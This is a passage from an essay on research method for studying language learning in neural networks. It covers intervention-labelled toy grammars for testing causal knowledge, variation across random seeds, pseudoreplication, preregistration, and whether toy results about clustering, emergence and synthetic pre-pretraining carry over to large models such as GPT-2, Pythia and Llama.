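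For the eight-token grammar, the training text should therefore include labeled interventions. Each sequence could start with a label showing whether someone set the first token, the second, or neither. If someone set a token, the label would also include the token they chose, so that a network reading from left to right receives information about a change to the second token before it predicts the first.

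Without these labels, interventions would look like exceptions to the grammar. If the hidden-coin program wrote the text and someone set the first token at random in a quarter of the sequences, an N would follow an M 7/8 of the time. Nothing in the text would show a network whether the other 1/8 came from interventions or from the ordinary rule.

The experimenter would train one network on text from each of the three programs and hold out some interventions. The training text could include the results of setting a token to m1, p1, n1 or q1, but show m2, p2, n2 and q2 only in ordinary sequences. The experimenter would then ask the network what comes second if someone sets the first token to m2, and what comes first if someone sets the second token to n2. In practice, the categories should be much larger, so that the training text can include interventions on dozens of tokens in each.

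Two questions for each program give six answers to score. A network that ignored the labels would always expect M and N to occur together and get two right. A network that treated every set token as uninformative would always answer 1/2 and get four right. To get all six right, the networks have to learn which interventions break the connection in their own text and extend this to new tokens.

A stronger test would use many small grammars in one training text, as Butkus and Kriegeskorte used many causal models. Each grammar would have its own name and tokens, and a third of them would come from each type of program. For most grammars, the text would report both types of intervention. For the test grammars, it would leave some out. The network would then have to use what it had learned from other grammars, and we can calculate the ideal answers:

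| What the text reports about a test grammar | Chance of N if someone sets the first token to an M | Chance of M if someone sets the second token to an N |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequences only | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Also that setting the first token to an M always leads to an N | 1 | 1/2 |
| Also that setting the first token to an M leads to N and Q equally often | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In the first row, all three programs are still possible, so the ideal answer is the average of their predictions. In the second row, only the forward program fits, so setting the second token should have no effect on the first token. In the third row, the backward program and the hidden coin are both still possible, and their predictions average 3/4.

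The first row tests whether a network treats association as causation. After reading only ordinary sequences, a network that did so would give setting an M a probability of 1 of leading to an N, when the correct probability is 2/3. The last column is the best test of causal knowledge, because the text contains no examples of setting the second token in these grammars. A network can answer 1/2 in one case and 3/4 in the other only by using the result of one intervention to predict the result of another.

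The controls that Lade and colleagues needed apply here too. One comparison network should be trained on the same number of sequences, but with ordinary sequences in place of all the reported interventions on the test grammars. Its answers for those grammars should stay at 2/3. Another should be trained on a text whose intervention labels are shuffled among the sequences, to check that the answers depend on the labels' content. The experimenter should also define "setting" a token before training, since the result for Mamba changed with the type of intervention.

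Even a perfect score on this test would not show whether the model can answer counterfactual questions, such as the one that distinguishes the two versions of the forward program. To test for that knowledge, the experimenter would also have to include worked counterfactual answers in the text for some grammars, like the inference strings of Butkus and Kriegeskorte, and hold out the answers for others.

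## What a toy result needs before it generalises

Even a network that answered all of those questions correctly would be only one network, trained once on one family of grammars. There are four ways to generalise a claim based on it, and each needs its own evidence.

| The claim extends to | What has to vary | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Other random starts | Starting weights and the order of the training examples | Many runs predict familiar sequences equally well but lack the clusters or fail on held-out combinations |
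| Other grammars of the same kind | Category sizes, category order, rules and the sample of text | The result appears only with certain sizes or orders |
| Other architectures and sizes | Type of network, depth and length of the vectors | The clusters or the rule disappear in deeper, wider or different networks |
| Models trained on natural data | The training data, with the same measurement | Models that handle the text well do not show the predicted pattern |

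### Random starts

Networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, can perform equally well on familiar sentences but follow different rules on new ones. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports consistent accuracy across seeds on familiar kinds of sentence. On sentences that revealed which rule a network had learned, some runs settled on one rule and others kept switching. *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020) reports that one type of recurrent network's accuracy on such a test ranged from 0.17 to 0.90.

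Training runs seem to disagree most when a rule is barely learnable. *The two clocks and the innovation window* (2026) trained networks on a parity rule, which depends on whether a group of bits contains an even or odd number of ones. With groups of four, all runs learned the rule at nearly the same time. With groups of six and 4,096 examples, two of three runs of a diffusion model learned it, while the third increasingly memorized the examples. With 16 times as many examples, only one of three learned it. By contrast, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found much the same large-scale structure in maps of tokens from four seeds of a small language model.

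A few successful runs are weak evidence that nearly all runs would succeed. If a network succeeds in only 37% of runs, three runs will still all succeed about one time in twenty. By the same standard, a hundred successes out of a hundred would rule out any success rate below about 97%. In the nested grammar of Wang and colleagues, the order in which predictions improved is based on a hundred runs, but the cluster plots come from a single run.

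### Other grammars and other networks

Wang and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of six versions of their grammar, with the categories in different orders, and broad categories emerged first every time. But all six versions kept category Q last and used the same category sizes.

A broader test draws the grammars themselves at random. Parley and colleagues did this with two types of network, so their result extends in two of the four directions. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) goes further by drawing a new language for every training sequence. Each language is a structural causal model with a few dozen randomly connected hidden nodes, whose changing states produce the tokens.

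Changing the training data can also remove a result. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) studies whether transformers tend to learn rules based on phrase structure or on word order. When trained on one altered dataset, transformers of every depth tested failed to generalize by phrase structure, and those with more than four layers showed no preference for either.

Network size affects clustering because a narrow network has little room to keep tokens apart. The networks in the nested-grammar study had one layer and stored each of 170 tokens as four numbers. At most four such vectors can all be perpendicular to one another, so tokens that behave alike are likely to end up close together. Abilities can also change with size. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that large models master "impossible" languages, such as English with its word order reversed.

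A toy result also needs a clear statement of what should stay the same when the network changes. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five possibilities: what a component does, when it develops, where it is, how it interacts with other components, and which region of the network's weights or internal states it corresponds to. A claim about clusters concerns the last of these, while "broad before narrow" concerns when a component develops.

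Trott tested two of these on attention heads, the components of a transformer that draw information from other tokens. He looked for heads that attend to the immediately preceding token, using nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Such heads appeared after about 1,000 training steps in nearly every case. Their development over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their location was less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they tended to form in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. The study did not test whether the models need these heads for their predictions.

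### Why many tokens are not many results

If 250 tokens from one network cluster by category, a statistical test across the tokens can give a tiny p-value. But the tokens share the same starting weights and training run, so the test provides little evidence about how another network would behave. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for the mistake of treating repeated measurements of one unit as independent samples. In its example, a computer-network simulation records a million data packets in one run, which gives "one experimental unit, observed a million times."

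A standard formula estimates how many independent observations such data is worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of tokens per network and ρ is the share of the variation in their scores that comes from differences between networks. If ρ is 0.5, then 250 tokens are worth 250 / 125.5, or about two independent observations. Doubling the vocabulary barely changes that number, but training a second network doubles it.

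Checkpoints from one training run and parts of one network also can't be assumed to be independent samples. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) used one run per condition, and states that successive training steps are not independent and that firm conclusions need at least five seeds. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats each training run as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as repeated measurements. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) shuffles attention head labels only within each layer when it estimates chance, because heads in the same layer receive the same inputs.

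Running more seeds reduces only the uncertainty that comes from variation between seeds. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared image networks with recordings of human brain activity. In one brain area, scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of at most 0.002, but the difference between untrained and trained networks could be anywhere from −0.014 to 0.004, depending on the choice of pictures. Similarly, training a hundred networks on one grammar can produce a precise result that holds only for that grammar.

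*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes the claim that some model can do a thing, which one model is enough to prove, from claims about models in general. It adds that even different language models are not fully independent, because their developers train them on similar data.

In *We need to talk about random seeds*, Bethard (2022) examined 85 papers on language processing and found that more than half used random seeds in risky ways.

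### Predictions registered in advance

Registering a prediction in advance guards against chance matches from choosing the layer, distance measure or checkpoint after seeing the results. In *Preregistering NLP Research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) recommend specifying a study and its expected findings before carrying it out. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), researchers put a time-stamped plan on a public platform, follow it as closely as possible and report any departures. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) explains that preregistration makes it harder to invent a hypothesis to fit the results or to report only the experiments that worked.

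For a larger version of the eight-token grammar, a researcher could register two predictions: "In at least 18 of 20 new networks, k-means with k = 4 on the second layer's hidden states will score above 0.8 on the adjusted Rand index, and none of 20 untrained networks will. After an M token, the N tokens that never followed it in training will get at least half the probability they would get under the category rule." These commit the researcher to a layer, an algorithm and a definition of failure. They also test category recovery separately from the rule, so one prediction can fail while the other succeeds.

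Registration is a weaker safeguard for toy experiments than for clinical trials because a small network may take only minutes to train, so a researcher could run the experiment first and register the result as a prediction. One remedy is to have someone else choose the grammar and the seeds after registration. Registration also can't fix a bad design, such as one that lacks a control. Researchers can still explore with some networks, register the resulting hypotheses and test them on new networks.

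### What toy grammars leave out

Most toy grammars lack four features of natural language that could change the clusters even if a network learned the rules equally well.

The first is ambiguity. Suppose a new token x in the eight-token grammar acts as an M half the time and as a P half the time. Its next-token profile is then halfway between those of m1 and p1, at a distance of 0.5 from each. A clustering algorithm has to put x's embedding in one group or the other, although neither is right. If earlier tokens show which role x has, x's hidden states could form two clusters, and the network could predict correctly every time. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) looks for components that use context to disambiguate English words, and follows them through 154 checkpoints of nine Pythia-14M seeds.

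Natural text also has very uneven word frequencies. Suppose there are 50 N tokens and two M tokens each occur only twice. About 92% of the time, the two M tokens will share no successor. Their next-token profiles are then exactly as far apart as those of an equally rare M and P, so next-token counts can't show which rare tokens belong together. A network might still group the two M tokens using other evidence, or mainly because both are rare.

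Categories in natural language overlap. "Dogs" is a noun, is plural and refers to animals, and each of these properties affects different predictions. K-means assigns a word to only one cluster, so it may recover grammatical number and miss animacy, or the reverse, even if the model represents both.

Finally, a large model uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose one number in a token's vector is 1 for M and −1 for P, and 100 others vary independently, with a variance of 1, for reasons unrelated to this grammar. The average squared distance is then 200 between two tokens from the same category and 204 between two from different categories. Random variation around these averages is about 28, so clustering would not find the categories, although the network could use that one number to distinguish them. Sharing weights could also have the opposite effect, since Brodjian and colleagues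 found that a variable became easier to edit when one hidden state had to serve several predictions.

### Broad before narrow, in a toy grammar and in GPT-2

The nested-grammar study and a study of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, reach similar-sounding conclusions about the order of learning. In the toy grammar, every string has the order M, N, P, Q, with filler at one end, and subcategories restrict which P goes with which Q. At step 15,000, after a prompt that allowed only ten of the 40 Q tokens, one network gave its 40 highest probabilities to those 40 tokens, so it had learned that a Q comes next but not which kind.

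In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) followed the smallest version of GPT-2 through 450 checkpoints as it learned from web text. They compared its predictions after verbs that take the same preposition, such as "give … to the" and "go … to the". They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical, to measure how much the predictions for two verbs differed. Predictions for verbs of giving separated from those for verbs of motion 50 training steps before predictions for verbs within each class began to differ. In another pair of classes, which included "speak with" and "spray with", both changes began together. Three seeds gave the same results.

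The two studies measure different things. Wang and colleagues compare broad classes with narrower ones. Their narrowest classes each contain ten interchangeable tokens, so the grammar has no word-specific behaviour to learn. Jian and Manning compare classes with individual words, and their verb classes are not nested. Jian and Manning also measure only predictions, so they provide no evidence about clusters of embeddings. Neither study replicates the other, though both findings fit the theory that networks learn the strongest statistical patterns first.

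In the GPT-2 result, the verb classes might differ because of the surrounding words, which is the problem Plate raised with Elman. Jian and Manning averaged each verb's predictions over natural sentences containing it, and sentences with "give" tend to have different nouns from sentences with "go". Their test of transitive and intransitive verbs avoids this problem because each pair of sentences differs only in the verb. In that test too, class-level behaviour appeared as soon as the predictions for individual verbs differed at all.

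They also compared GPT-2 with plain counts of the words after each verb. In the counts, differences between individual verbs appeared before the classes did, so simple counting doesn't explain why the classes appeared first in GPT-2. A table of counts reduced to its strongest patterns would be a harder test, because the classes might appear first there too.

A study connecting the toy and GPT-2 results directly would follow all three levels in the same network: a broad class, a class within it and the individual word. This would require adding tokens with their own co-occurrence patterns to the toy grammar and nested classes to the GPT-2 study. Wang and colleagues say that extrapolating from their results to large language models is "not easy".

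### Generated grammars and larger models

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, asked whether a generated grammar can reproduce three phenomena known from larger models:

- Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current context and help to copy what came next.
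- Function vectors are internal vectors that summarise a task from examples in the prompt.
- The Hydra effect occurs when later layers compensate for a layer that a researcher has disabled.

A network of 17 million parameters was trained on text from a grammar with nested documents, sections, paragraphs and sentences. An identical network was trained on text in which the probabilities of each token depended only on the previous few. The first network developed induction heads and function vectors at around step 6,000 and also showed the Hydra effect, while the second showed none of the three. Induction heads and the Hydra effect developed similarly in OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters.

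This is good evidence that a small grammar can produce mechanisms like those of a much larger model, but weaker evidence that hierarchy is the cause. In the comparison text, once a network has learned the fixed probabilities, looking further back doesn't improve its predictions, so training doesn't favour copying. A third text, with repeated phrases but no nesting, would separate the effect of hierarchy from that of repetition. Rohweder and colleagues claim that hierarchy is sufficient, not that it is necessary. They also note that their grammar omits many local complexities of language, and that it is unclear whether the phenomena scale the same way in the largest models.

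Another approach is to train a model on an invented language and then on natural text, which directly tests whether toy structure helps with real language. Earlier work attributed the benefit to grammar. For example, learning to match brackets might prepare a model for nested phrases. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested this explanation on models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026).

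Training on interleaved brackets for 500 steps raised average scores on ten general tests by at least 0.6 points in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and natural text, with models of up to 3 billion parameters. The benefit persisted at 7 billion. Models got better at retrieving a list from earlier in the text in all 12 combinations, but showed a stable gain in judging grammar in only one. At 3 billion parameters, an invented task without a formal grammar helped almost as much as the brackets (1.2 points against 1.3). The toy result therefore held in larger models, but these findings do not support the grammatical explanation for it.

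Most of these figures come from single runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if it exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints, which measures variation within one run rather than between seeds. They repeated one comparison with three seeds. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) finds that spending the same computation on natural text works as well or better, though it mainly measures how well models predict text rather than how well they do on other tasks.

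### When an ability counts as emergent

Researchers call an ability emergent when it appears suddenly as a model or its training grows. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, propose three conditions:

1. Performance on a task that needs the ability jumps.
2. Performance on several tasks jumps at the same time.
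3. The jumps coincide with the model's learning of a regularity in the process that generates the data.

The eight-token grammar can't meet the second condition because it has only one task. Lubana and colleagues used a language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties in ten classes, and trained transformers to write sentences, unscramble them and build them from given words. The networks learned grammar after about 100 steps and began to learn which subjects, verbs and objects go together at around step 1,000. Shortly after that, they suddenly got better at unscrambling sentences and building them from given words.

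Matching nouns with descriptions took longer. Training included only some of the valid pairs, so a network that only memorized pairs could score at most 20%. The networks reached 30–35%, which means they had generalized to new pairs. The researchers explain this with percolation theory, where a line joins a noun and a property whenever they occur together. At first the lines form many small, separate groups, but large groups form after roughly √(900 × 18,000) ≈ 4,000 lines. A network could then infer that two words in the same group belong together even if it has never seen them paired.

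The theory predicts that quadrupling the number of properties should double the training needed, and the results for description matched this. Unscrambling needed eight times as much, which the theory does not explain. The results, averaged over three seeds, support the claim that the networks learned classes and used them for new combinations. But the definition of emergence requires only a regularity in the data, so an ability can be emergent without any knowledge of causes.

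### Two inferences that fail

A small network's success on a toy grammar doesn't show that large models have causal concepts. The network may have succeeded because its categories never overlapped or because it had only one task. If its training text contained no information about interventions, its success isn't evidence of causal knowledge even in that network.

A failed control undermines the evidence from one toy experiment but leaves open whether other models, including large ones, have causal concepts. The argument from three generators with identical output also applies less directly to large models, because their training text describes causes and experiments.

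Some lessons from toy networks carry over to large models. A single toy network that does something can refute the claim that no network trained on text can do it. If a method finds structure even in random networks, researchers who apply it to a large model also need to compare the results with those from a random network. Mathematical results apply to networks of any size that meet their assumptions.

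Evidence about large models has to come from those models, and it needs the same care. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (Chen, Miller and colleagues, 2026) studied ten kinds of change to English sentences, such as turning a statement into a question or making it passive. In Pythia-410M, the differences between the original and changed sentences formed separate clusters by kind of change. The clusters overlapped early in training, so training helped to separate them. But the researchers averaged over all the words, and a passive sentence usually adds "was" and "by", so the clusters may partly reflect those words.

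They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a larger model, to make the changes. It got 96% of single changes exactly right, but at most 9% of new combinations of two. When the training data left out the intermediate sentence, it also got none of the familiar combinations exactly right, so the failure wasn't specific to new ones. The clusters and the failures come from different models, and the fine-tuning dataset was small. The result is a reason not to infer a usable rule from clusters in natural-language models, but it doesn't show what larger or newer models can do.

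*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews 140 studies of the mechanisms behind syntax in language models. A minority report mixed or critical findings, which suggest that models rely heavily on surface patterns. Even a firm answer about syntax would not show whether a model has learned abstract causal rules. To find that out, researchers would have to test the large model itself on held-out interventions, as with the eight-token grammar.
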